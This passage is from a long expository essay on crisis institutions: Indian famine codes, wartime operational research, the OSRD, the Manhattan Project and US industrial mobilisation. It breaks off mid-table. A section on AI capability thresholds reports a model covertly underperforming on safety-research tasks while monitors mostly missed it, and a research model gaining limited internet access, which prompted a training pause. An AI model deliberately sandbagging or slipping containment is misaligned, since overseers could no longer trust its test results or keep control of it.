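Paying hungry people in cash makes sense only if there is food to buy, as there was in most Indian famines of the nineteenth century. Drought stopped work in the fields, so labourers lost their wages, but other parts of the country still had grain. Baird Smith, who reported on the famine of 1860–61, called India's famines "rather famines of work than of food".

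Traders send grain where they can sell it at a profit, so they won't send it to a district where people have no money, however hungry they are. Such a district may even lose the grain it has. Sen (1987), in *Africa and India*, gives the examples of Ireland in the 1840s and the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973, where food left for places whose residents could pay more. Relief wages can reverse the flow. When labourers spend them on grain, the local price rises. Once it exceeds the price elsewhere by more than the cost of transport, traders bring grain in. The government has to create the jobs, since no private employer will hire thousands of destitute people during a drought, but it does not have to deliver all the grain itself.

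The mechanism needs transport. Before the railways, grain could cost four rupees in one bazaar and one and a half in another less than thirty miles away, because no usable road joined them. Railways let a famine district draw supplies from more than 2,000 miles away, up from about 100. The mechanism also needs open access to the relief works, because the higher prices hurt anyone who buys food without earning a relief wage.

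Above all, relief depends on somebody elsewhere having grain to spare. In 1896–97 the harvest failed across most of India, but the government, committed to free trade, would neither import grain nor stop exports. Relief wages were so low that workers grew weak, and epidemics spread among them. The World Peace Foundation puts the deaths at 5.5 million.

In his assessment of the codes, Drèze finds that from 1880 to 1896 officials were very successful at stopping local crop failures from turning into famines, after two decades of repeated disaster. He grants that this is hard to prove, since the weather varied and the records are poor. The railways were also spreading in those years. Officials did not always succeed, and the World Peace Foundation counts 250,000 deaths in north Bihar in 1888–89. Maharatna (1992), in *The Demography of Indian Famines*, compared districts in the major famines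 that followed and found no clear sign that deaths rose less where the government gave more relief. He blames relief that came late, was too small or was too harsh. Officials sometimes cut wages or demanded more work just to keep down the number of people on relief.

### Bengal in 1943

A code also has no effect until somebody invokes it. In 1943 wartime demand and government purchases drove up the price of rice in Bengal, after a cyclone had damaged the crop. Declaring a famine under the province's Famine Code would have committed its government to feeding people, and the government avoided that commitment by never declaring one. Drèze writes that the authorities ignored the code deliberately, for political reasons, and that this may account for a large part of the deaths. In his book *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen cites the governor's explanation that Bengal did not have enough food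 to supply the rations the code prescribed.

The official inquiry estimated 1.5 million deaths. Sen later calculated about 3 million, which is also the World Peace Foundation's figure.

Bengal was ruled by a democracy, but Bengalis could not vote in British general elections, and Britain had postponed its own because of the war. Bengal had elected provincial ministers, but most adults could not vote for them, and the governor and the viceroy answered to London. Bengal is therefore not an exception to Sen's thesis about independent democracies. It shows that good rules offer little protection when the people who need them cannot punish officials who ignore them.

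### Maharashtra, 1970–73

Independent India kept the codes, usually under the name of Scarcity Manuals, but dropped the old policy of not interfering in the grain trade. The codes' best-documented success came in Maharashtra, the western state that includes Bombay, where about 50 million people lived through three years of drought in a row. In 1972–73 the state's farmers harvested 47 per cent as much cereal as they had five years earlier, and those in Bhir, the worst-hit district, harvested 17 per cent.

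Maharashtra offered work to everyone who wanted it. In May 1973 nearly 5 million people attended the relief works each day, and in Bhir district average attendance that spring reached 35 per cent of the rural population. As a share of the population, attendance across the state was nearly eight times Bihar's in 1967.

Food deliveries went much less well. Government ration shops were supposed to supply 12 kilograms of grain per person each month, but in 1973 they supplied less than 4. The law banned private traders from filling the gap with grain from other states, but they did so anyway. Household surveys suggest that people ate roughly 2.5 million tonnes more than the official supply figures account for, and Drèze attributes most of the difference to smuggling. State officials quietly approved. One former district head told Drèze that, fearing food riots, he had seized a trainload of government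 grain bound for another state with the local stationmaster's help.

People still ate less, but the wages helped to spread the shortage. In the ten worst-hit districts, farm labourers ate about 21 per cent less cereal than in 1967–68, and large farmers about 18 per cent less. Landowners ate less to avoid selling animals and land. If the poorest third had borne the whole shortfall, many of them would probably have died.

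Drèze argues that the state government honoured such an expensive promise mostly because of public pressure. Labourers regarded the work as their right. When officials were slow to provide it, crowds surrounded government offices or stopped an official's jeep, and women were especially forceful. Village politicians wanted credit for bringing relief works to their villages. Newspapers covered the drought closely, and members of the state legislature asked 696 questions about it in 1973 alone. The district heads, young career officials responsible for millions of people, also saw a chance to build their reputations. Bengal had a similar manual in 1943 but few of these pressures.

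The relief was far from generous. The state opened too few relief works in the first half of 1972, and in mid-1973 a day's pay bought slightly less than a kilogram of cereal. Many of the projects were also of doubtful use. Workers broke nearly 30 million cubic metres of stone, which the state took years to use up.

### Did Maharashtra avert a famine?

Drèze found that mortality rose "little if at all". In the figures he preferred, the rural death rate even fell, from 14.5 per thousand in 1972 to 13.1 in 1973. But another official figure for 1973 was 15.6, though it came with a warning to treat it with caution.

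Maharatna, writing later with revised data, concludes that the drought did kill people. The final official death rate for the whole state was 13.6 per thousand in 1973, compared with an average of 12.2 for the years on either side. In a population of 50.4 million, the difference comes to about 70,000 deaths. Maharatna reached a higher estimate, about 133,000 excess deaths, by projecting the pre-drought fall in death rates forward and comparing it with registered deaths in 1972 and 1973, corrected for deaths that nobody registered. This estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier fall would have continued. Infant mortality rose the most.

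He still thinks relief may have limited the damage, given how many people went through the crisis and how long it lasted. His district figures offer only weak support for this. Deaths rose less where more people were on relief, but the correlation is just −0.19 across 26 districts, which could easily be chance. The largest increases came in the east of the state, where harvests were better and there was less relief. Hungry migrants may have gone there and died.

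The World Peace Foundation treats the case inconsistently. Its essay on censorship and starvation refers to "the 1973 Maharashtra famine", but its January 2025 table of great famines leaves Maharashtra out. The table includes only famines that killed at least 100,000 people, a cut-off chosen mainly to keep the list manageable, according to *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (de Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, 2025). Maharatna's lower and higher estimates of the deaths in Maharashtra fall on either side of that cut-off. Relief probably kept the disaster from becoming far worse, and that describes the case better than calling it a famine that never happened.

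Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties and censored the press in June 1975, two years after the worst of the drought. These dates do not support the essay's further suggestion that the famine struck just as India was descending into its "emergency", which would fit the argument that censorship lets people starve. A formal state of emergency had been in force since the war with Pakistan in December 1971, but newspapers and opposition politicians still pressed the government over relief.

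### Famine warning now

The modern counterpart of the codes' warning signs is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which aid agencies and governments use to rate an area's hunger from phase 1 to phase 5, famine. Broadly, phase 5 requires that a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, that about 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, and that two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger and related disease. A warning at that point is late, so the useful warnings are the lower phases and the forecasts. De Waal and colleagues point out that an IPC forecast of famine is a success if the famine does not happen. They also note that a strict local definition can miss much of a famine. They count one in South Sudan from 2014 to 2018, but the IPC classified famine there only briefly, in 2017.

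Unlike a declaration under the Famine Codes, an IPC rating does not oblige anybody to open relief works or pay for food. Donors and governments decide for themselves how to respond.

The measuring can also stop. The United States has funded the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) since the mid-1980s. When the World Peace Foundation checked the network's website on 25 February 2025, a few weeks after the Trump administration froze foreign aid, it found only a notice that the site was unavailable. The foundation compared losing the network to telling emergency doctors to carry on without specialist tests. The network depended on one government's aid budget, so cutting aid could stop the monitoring even though nobody had decided that famine no longer needed watching.

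Cuts in food aid seem to do more harm in autocracies than in democracies. Food Manufacturing's *Hunger Rises as Food Aid Falls* presents research on 110 countries between 2000 and 2020, which found that food insecurity rose after sharp drops in aid to autocracies but not after similar drops in aid to democracies. Undernourishment rose by about 2 percentage points in Eswatini, an absolute monarchy, after a cut in 2010, and fell by about 3 points in democratic Mongolia after a cut in 2007. This fits Sen's argument about elections, but the data end before the cuts of 2025 and measure undernourishment rather than famine deaths. A government also needs money to replace lost aid, and replacing it is harder when several donors withdraw at once.

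### Capability thresholds for AI

AI companies have written something like famine codes for themselves. A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will act. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two such levels for dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them during development too. As with the famine codes, a test leads to a declared status, which triggers measures chosen beforehand.

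Developers do most of the measuring, but governments have begun to check them. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models for cyberattacks.

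A famine test has an advantage over AI tests, because hungry people had every reason to reveal their need by turning up at the works, whereas an AI model may perform below its ability. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes matched coding tasks on which GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as research into AI capabilities, but only about 10 per cent when presented as safety research. The company's monitors mostly missed this. A model that behaved the same way in a threshold test, which these were not, could receive too low a rating.

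Fewer people also have the power to act under OpenAI's 2025 framework than under Maharashtra's relief rules. In Maharashtra, labourers could force the state to expand relief by arriving in large numbers and making trouble if it turned them away. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety staff advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions with oversight from a board committee.

OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes pause training. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without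 live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Losing eleven days matters to a company in a race, so the pause is good evidence that a developer can act on a warning. It is weaker evidence that thresholds work, because a breach of containment triggered the pause, not a test score that crossed a limit set in advance, and OpenAI itself chose when to stop and when to resume.

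OpenAI can also change its rules. Its 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included acknowledging the change publicly and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but OpenAI would make that judgement itself. Bengal's government was in a similar position in 1943, because it decided whether to declare a famine and would have had to find the food if it did. An outside body with the power to order a pause, as some bills before the US Congress propose, would make the decision without bearing the burden of it.

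Even then, the order would help only if the measures it triggered worked. Officials in Maharashtra knew how to hire people to break stone, and they knew that grain would come in once people had wages to buy it. AI developers can restrict access to a dangerous model or monitor what it does, but they have much less experience of how well those measures work.

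## How governments brought scientists into the war

British air defence planners in the early 1930s had no proven remedy to write rules for, as famine officials had. Germany was rearming, and nobody could detect bombers far enough away for fighters to reach them in time. In 1928 an official committee had concluded that listening for engines was the only method with any hope of success. Britain had a much better method within seven years, because the Air Ministry asked outside scientists for help and then let them see how air defence worked.

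### The Tizard Committee and radar

Late in 1934 H. E. Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, pointed out how primitive the warning system was and suggested a committee of scientists. Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College London, chaired the committee, whose members included the physicist Patrick Blackett. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), Wimperis talked to Robert Watson-Watt, who studied how radio waves travel through the upper atmosphere and thought radio might locate aircraft. A transmitter would send out pulses, an aircraft would reflect a little of the energy, and the delay before the echo would give the aircraft's distance.

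In May 1935 a small team began work on radar at a disused airfield at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast. The Treasury allowed it £12,300 for the first year. By the end of July the team could detect aircraft 39 miles away, and by 1938 five radar stations covered south-east England.

The radar stations were of little use until the Royal Air Force (RAF) learned to act on their reports. In 1936, at Tizard's urging, a few RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, began trials at Biggin Hill to work out how to guide fighters to a moving bomber. The trials took up to two years, and the Air Ministry's history credits them with the technique that won the Battle of Britain. Other scientists followed the reports from the stations to the operations rooms, looking for delays and errors. They found that RAF staff with six months' practice read the radar screens better than the scientists did.

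In 1938 people began calling this work *operational research*, meaning the study of how the forces used their equipment rather than the invention of more of it. In the summer of 1939 Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, asked to keep a group of the scientists at his headquarters permanently. Hardly anyone else understood radar, and the group could also tell the designers what the next sets needed to do. By March 1945 about 200 scientists were doing similar work for RAF commands at home and overseas.

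### Blackett and the convoys

Blackett had fought at the Battle of Jutland as a young naval officer before he became a physicist. In 1941 he moved to Coastal Command, which hunted German submarines (U-boats) from the air, and then to the Admiralty. *Blackett's War*, McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name, describes an early success against the U-boats. Aircraft were dropping depth charges set to explode 100 to 150 feet down, the depth a U-boat could reach in the average time between its dive and the attack. Few did any damage. Blackett's colleague E. J. Williams realised that aircrews could not tell where a U-boat was after it had been underwater that long, so only those still near the surface were worth attacking. The crews changed to a shallower setting and a tighter pattern, and a much larger share of attacks succeeded.

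The convoy problem was how many merchant ships should sail together under escort. Royal Navy doctrine was against large convoys. Blackett's group compared past losses and found that a convoy lost about the same number of ships whatever its size. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, convoys averaging 32 ships lost 2.5 per cent of their ships, and convoys averaging 54 lost 1.1 per cent.

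*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, an American naval analysis, found the same pattern in 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column below uses the midpoint of each size range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Average ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
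| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

Suppose 120 ships have to cross. Six convoys of 20 would lose five or six ships in all and need about 39 escorts. Two convoys of 60 would lose two in all and need about 14 escorts, leaving 25 to strengthen the screen.

One reason is that a large convoy is not much easier to find than a small one. The American analysis assumed that the distance at which a U-boat could detect a convoy grew with the cube root of the number of ships, *n*. Grouping ships also divides the number of separate targets by *n*. If *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times U-boats would find the ships sailing alone, and *N<sub>c</sub>* the number of times they would find the same ships in convoys, then

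$$\frac{N_c}{N_i}=\frac{n^{1/3}}{n}=n^{-2/3}$$

For convoys of 64 ships, the ratio is 1/16. Even if a U-boat gets into position, it can sink only a few ships, because a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards crosses three or four columns no matter how many the convoy has.

Larger convoys have a further, geometric advantage if the navy pools its escorts as well. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) gives the example of a convoy with four times as many ships. It covers four times the area, but its perimeter is only twice as long, so four times as many escorts can guard it twice as densely.

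This explanation came later. Blackett relied on the loss records, and before he recommended larger convoys he asked himself whether he would want his own children to cross in a large convoy or a small one. The Admiralty took his advice and losses fell sharply, but more escorts, better weapons and wider air cover arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to larger convoys.

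The result also depended on how the Germans fought. Their most admired captains slipped inside a convoy and sank ships one by one. Royal Navy analysts worried that U-boats might instead fire long-range salvos into the convoy from outside, which would have made large convoys much more vulnerable. Lloyd and colleagues confirmed this with a computer simulation based on two real convoys. Germany never adopted this tactic. It had no operational research to suggest it, and Nazi propaganda celebrated individual aces.

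Convoys also slowed deliveries. The American analysts estimated that ships in the US coastal trade in June 1943 carried only 69 per cent of the cargo they could have carried alone, because they waited in port for convoys to form and then sailed slowly. With monthly losses at sea of 4 per cent in convoy and 20 per cent alone, convoys would take six or seven months to deliver more cargo in total than ships sailing alone. A commander could compare that with how long the war was likely to last.

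### What the advisers needed

Blackett came upon the question of convoy size while studying the value of escorts. He later observed that the analysts had usually found the most important problems themselves, rather than being given them by staff officers. Air Marshal John Slessor was one commander who objected to this, complaining that scientists "must stick to their lasts", meaning keep to their own trade.

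Scientists also had to be close to the people making decisions. When Fighter Command's research section moved briefly from headquarters to a site near Watford in 1943, its work soon fell below standard. At a meeting its scientists did not attend, Coastal Command chose to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace its depth charges. The Air Ministry's history calls the choice almost certainly a mistake. Waters (2023), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, recalls finding an earlier study in the Admiralty's vaults, a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by a reserve officer named Appleyard. The Admiralty had printed it in early 1918 and then ignored it.

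The scientists' access let them advise, but officers made the decisions. This worked well for depth-charge settings, which one command could change and then check against results, but badly for deciding whether heavy bombers should hunt U-boats or bomb Germany. The services were rivals and had firm beliefs about what bombers were for. McCue writes that Blackett's figures did not influence that decision, and that the services came close to the right allocation only when the United States insisted on how American-built bombers should be used.

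### Bush and the OSRD

In September 1940 a mission organised by Tizard took British military secrets to the United States, including the cavity magnetron, which generated the very short radio waves needed for better radar. Britain lacked the spare industrial capacity to exploit the magnetron fully, but the Americans had just set up an organisation that could do so.

Vannevar Bush, an engineer and former vice president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Before the war, the US federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics did not want its money because they feared for their freedom. In June 1940, eighteen months before Pearl Harbor, Bush and a few colleagues persuaded President Roosevelt to create a committee for military research. Roosevelt expanded it into the OSRD a year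 later. *Second World War and the Direction of Medical Innovation* notes that medical research was added only then.

Gross and Sampat (2023) explain in *America, Jump-Started* that the OSRD chose its problems together with the armed forces. Its main criterion was whether a project would help win the current war, so the atomic bomb took priority over advanced rockets, which seemed more useful for a future war. The OSRD gave little weight to commercial prospects, and it was limited more by a shortage of good researchers than by money.

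Bush's OSRD signed contracts with universities and companies rather than bringing these researchers into the civil service. It chose whichever contractors could deliver good results fastest. Radar was too complicated to divide among many small teams, so the OSRD concentrated it in a new Radiation Laboratory at MIT. Malaria research, by contrast, involved testing thousands of compounds, so officials shared them out among laboratories to prevent gaps and duplication. In the penicillin programme, officials passed findings between companies while trying to protect commercial secrets.

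Bush wanted companies to cooperate, so he often let them keep the patents on what they invented with public money, provided that the military could use the inventions without paying royalties. Senator Harley Kilgore objected that this turned publicly funded knowledge into private property, and that most of the money went to big business and a few elite universities. He wanted public ownership of patents, money spread more widely, and researchers who answered to elected officials. Bush preferred to let scientists run the research and fund the best people wherever they were. The OSRD closed after the war, but the argument continued.

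New devices also had to reach the forces. The large laboratories brought together researchers, manufacturers and military users, and from 1943 an Office of Field Service sent scientists to the war zones. Mass-producing weapons was a separate and far larger job.

The OSRD signed 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices, or about $4 million each. The contractors reported 7,910 inventions and worked on radar, sonar, rockets, early electronic computing, malaria treatments, vaccines and the mass production of penicillin. They also did the first research on the atomic bomb. Some projects failed, including an attempt to make penicillin synthetically. At the peak of the war, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war.

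### What it left behind

Gross and Sampat also measured whether the effects lasted. They divided the country into clusters, each made up of one technology in one county, and counted patents from 1930 to 1970. For each cluster they calculated an "OSRD rate", the share of its patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that the OSRD had funded. Their main model is:

$$\ln(\text{Patents})_{ict}=\sum_{t=1931}^{1970}\beta_t\,\ln(\text{OSRD rate})_{ic}\cdot\text{Year}_t+\alpha_{ic}+\delta_t+\varepsilon_{ict}$$

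The county is *i*, the technology is *c* and the year is *t*. The term *α* accounts for lasting differences between clusters, *δ* accounts for changes that affected every cluster in a given year, and *ε* is what the model leaves unexplained. The coefficient *β<sub>t</sub>* measures how closely patenting in year *t* followed wartime funding.

Before 1940, patenting grew at similar speeds in clusters with high and low OSRD rates. In the more heavily funded clusters it jumped during the war, fell back when the war ended and then grew rapidly. Doubling a cluster's OSRD rate was associated with about 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

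Much of this growth came from companies that moved in or started up later, and the wartime inventors and their employers do not account for it. The same places also gained jobs and new firms in related industries. Continued federal money helped, but the growth did not depend on it.

The OSRD did not choose places at random, so it may have picked technologies that were about to grow anyway. The similar growth before 1940 and the military reasons for its choices make this less likely but do not rule it out. The method also measures gaps between clusters, so an engineer who left Ohio for Boston would widen the gap even if the country invented no more than before. Gross and Sampat therefore compared American patenting with foreign patenting in the technologies the OSRD had funded. The two diverged sharply after the war, which suggests that the country as a whole gained, as well as the local clusters.

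### Which crises suit the model

Gross and Sampat (2020) point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people looking for a wartime template usually choose the Manhattan Project and overlook the OSRD, which started the atomic research and dozens of other programmes. They think several parts of the OSRD's approach are still useful, especially in a crisis, but warn against applying it too widely.

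Wartime research was unusual because the armed forces could say what they needed and were also the customer. Once a radar set worked, nobody had to persuade millions of people to buy one. A government that wants households to replace their heating can't rely on invention alone, because each household has to decide to switch. Speed also mattered more than cost during the war, which justified concentrating money and favouring large companies in ways that would be harder to defend in normal times.

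Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, set out four choices that any such programme faces:

- whether officials or researchers set the priorities
- whether to concentrate the money or spread it
- who owns the patents
- how to limit the disruption to other research

The answers depend on the problem and on what already exists. In 1940 Vannevar Bush had to invent a way for Washington to fund outside research. By 2020 the United States had a large drug industry and decades of experience with federal research grants. Even so, some scientists and politicians called for a Manhattan Project against COVID-19 (Gross and Sampat, *Crisis Innovation*, 2022).

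### The Manhattan Project as an institution

The Army took charge of building the bomb in 1942, under General Leslie Groves. The project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. That was over three times as much as all the OSRD's contracts. Most of it went on the factories that produced uranium and plutonium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. The laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for only a few per cent.

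Groves kept the Manhattan Project secret partly by telling people only what they needed to know for their jobs. Most workers and most members of Congress did not know what the project was making. The government paid for everything, owned the result and was the only customer.

The scientists had little say over how the government used the bomb. In June 1945, four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised officials that they saw no acceptable alternative to using it directly against Japan. That month a group at the University of Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to international observers first. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had received detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition did not reach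 Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. It wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give AI priority for scarce supplies, which looked more like the OSRD than the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

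President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing the two in urgency and ambition. He ordered the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which AI could speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials. The mission's purpose was different from the Manhattan Project's, because it would use AI for science, largely with help from companies that already make the models, and would not give the government the leading model.

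Others want an effort of that size devoted to safety. In *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, a 2023 Politico article, the economist Samuel Hammond proposed that the government bring the leading companies together to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety measures. He also wanted highly secure government data centres for the riskiest experiments. This is a better use of the comparison than calling for a race, because competing companies have too little reason to pay for safety research that also benefits their rivals.

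The Manhattan Project worked partly because its physicists knew what success would look like, and in July 1945 they tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert and it exploded. AI researchers have no comparable test to prove that a very capable model is safe. The project could also work in secret, because a weapon can be useful to a government that shares it with nobody. Secrecy would do more harm in AI safety, because a safety method protects people only if every developer of dangerous models uses it, including those abroad.

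In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks nuclear comparisons are steering AI policy in the wrong direction. She does find one of them useful, because an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually hurt millions of people. But unlike a missile, which does its damage directly, a released model may do harm later, when people misuse it. She wants the US government to have time to deal with these dangers, and a race would take that time away.

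Her point about authority also shows how much AI differs from the Manhattan Project. In 1945, scientists protested that an elected government would not listen to them about a weapon it owned. Now companies own the AI models, and the government is often the one asking for a say.

In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral proposes replacing the nuclear analogy with the international effort to map human DNA, which she sees as an example of directing a powerful technology towards public benefit. That project published its data quickly and set aside part of its budget to study ethical and social effects. It is an attractive model for medical AI or public datasets, but a poor one for dangerous capabilities, because quick publication would spread them.

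### Who has the experts now

Most of the experts worked outside government in 1940, as they do in AI today, but what governments can offer them has changed. The Admiralty hired Blackett for £1,200 a year, and no company was trying to outbid it. American universities and firms employed the people Bush needed, but the government was the main buyer of military technology, and many scientists wanted to help defeat Germany and Japan.

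AI companies have enormous private funding and many customers besides the government. In 2025 the combined capital investment of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta was roughly ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, and much of it went into data centres. Meta reportedly offered some leading researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. A government can still pay for research, but these companies no longer depend on its business.

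Britain has built the stronger of the two government institutes. It started in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That year it had a budget of about £66 million, more than 100 technical staff and salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. Its senior recruits had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some leading researchers will accept lower pay to work for the government.

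The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Ordinary federal pay rules limit most specialists to under $200,000 a year, far less than they could earn at the companies whose models they examine. Even so, it also recruited well in 2024, when Paul Christiano, who had led AI alignment research at OpenAI, became its head of AI safety.

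Both institutes have relied on voluntary agreements for access to models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute examine major new models before and after release, and later that year the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies. Some of this access came early enough for a company to fix what the testers found, but the company decides which version to hand over, how long the testers have and how much to tell them about its training.

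Blackett's position was much better. He worked inside the organisation he was studying, had its records and could pursue questions nobody had asked him. Governments could give AI researchers something similar without building another Los Alamos, by placing a few dozen public scientists inside each leading company, with access to its training records and freedom to choose their own questions. This would cost very little by wartime standards. The companies would have to let them in, though, whereas Dowding had asked his scientists to stay.

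## Directing industry under emergency powers

The United States had almost no munitions industry in 1939, but it had the world's largest car industry. In 1937 the country built 4.7 million cars and about 3,100 aircraft. In 1944 it built nearly 100,000 aircraft and hardly any cars. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* describes how almost all of industry stayed under private management during this conversion, while the government became its main customer, main investor and supplier of last resort for scarce metals.

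### Law and money

Congress gave President Roosevelt power over industry in stages. In the summer of 1940 it let the armed forces negotiate contracts without competitive bids and put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The conscription law passed that September let him compel manufacturers to accept orders. Two War Powers Acts followed Pearl Harbor, and the second, in March 1942, gave him broad authority to ration materials and punish anyone who broke the rules.

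American companies had spent the 1930s with idle factories and did not want to pay for new ones that might be useless after the war, so the US government took on most of the risk. Its Defense Plant Corporation, set up in August 1940, built plants and leased them to companies. Firms that used their own money could write off the cost against tax over five years. By the end of the war, the government had paid for roughly two-thirds of the new manufacturing capacity. Most military contracts covered a company's costs and added a fixed fee, usually about 5 per cent, which protected firms from losses but gave them little reason to economise.

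In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board (WPB) under Donald Nelson, an executive from the retailer Sears. Nelson could allocate materials, requisition property and make any producer take war orders. He soon stopped civilian car production, and the last car left the line on 10 February. The car companies then made more than half of the country's aircraft engines and all of the Army's trucks. International Silver, which had made tableware, switched to surgical instruments, machine-gun clips and petrol bombs.

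However, Nelson let the Army and Navy keep placing their own contracts. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later blamed many of his troubles on this. Gropman doubts that Nelson had much choice, because the services had bought their own weapons since the eighteenth century and many of the WPB's staff came from companies that wanted to sell to the military. But this arrangement meant that the people ordering the weapons did not have to work out whether the country could make them.

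### The feasibility dispute

The WPB's planning committee made that calculation. Its chairman was the economist Robert Nathan, and its chief analyst was Simon Kuznets, who had pioneered the measurement of national income. They estimated what the whole economy could produce, subtracted what civilians and the rest of the economy needed, and compared the remainder with the cost of everything the military wanted. They then checked the result against supplies of metal, machine tools and labour.

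In February 1942 planners at the War Production Board (WPB) put the limit for that year at \$40 billion of munitions and war construction, but \$47 billion was already scheduled. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, decided to try for the higher figure anyway. By October the gap was much wider. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record a 1943 objective of \$97 billion, including work left over from 1942, against a limit that Kuznets put at \$75 billion. Aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take \$49 billion, leaving \$26 billion for everything else instead of the planned \$48 billion. Stacy May, the WPB's head of statistics, reached a similar conclusion by looking at metal supplies. Copper was 26 per cent short of what the programme needed, and aluminium was 14 per cent short.

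Ordering too much did more harm than missing a target. Contractors hoarded metal in case it ran out, and builders used steel and labour on factories that would never get enough materials to run. According to HistoryNet, economists feared that a country in that position could end up with tanks without treads and aircraft without spark plugs.

General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, recommended that the economists' reports be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful people". But on 13 October the WPB resolved to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the country could not carry out the programme. Kuznets had suggested that the generals could save face by moving some deliveries into 1944 instead of cancelling them. In November the Joint Chiefs cut the 1943 programme to about \$80 billion.

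The economists were right about the total. Factories made about \$56 billion worth of munitions in 1943, and construction added far less than the roughly \$41 billion needed to reach \$97 billion. But they were too pessimistic about manpower. Two members of the committee doubted that the country could spare more than 7.5 million men for the Army, and Nelson objected when Roosevelt announced a target of 10.8 million for all the armed forces. The forces eventually exceeded that target by more than a million and were well supplied.

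### The Controlled Materials Plan

The government also needed a better way to share out metal. At first, officials ranked contracts, and a manufacturer had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2. No official wanted the blame for a late delivery, so A-1 ratings multiplied, and contractors passed them on to their own suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added higher ones. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how an A-1 rating became a "hunting license" for materials, which let a manufacturer look for them but did not guarantee a supply.

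The Controlled Materials Plan, which the WPB announced in November 1942, replaced ranks with quantities. It covered steel, copper and aluminium, and it ran like this every quarter:

1. Seven "claimant agencies", including the War Department, the Navy and the Office of Civilian Supply, stated how much of each metal their programmes needed.
2. The WPB added up the requests and compared them with expected supply.
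3. A committee of the WPB cut the requests and gave each agency an allotment of each metal.
4. Each agency reduced its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
5. Each contractor kept what it needed and passed the rest to its subcontractors. Every order carried an allotment number, which worked as a ration ticket.
6. The mills honoured those numbers and reported their shipments to the WPB. A cheat risked a \$10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

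Makers of common parts that went to many different customers got their allotments directly from the WPB.

The table gives an example with invented numbers, in thousands of tons. In it, the WPB protects aircraft completely and cuts merchant ships by 20 per cent and Army equipment by 30 per cent.

| Programme | Steel: asked → allotted | Copper: asked → allotted | Aluminium: asked → allotted |
|---|---|---|---|
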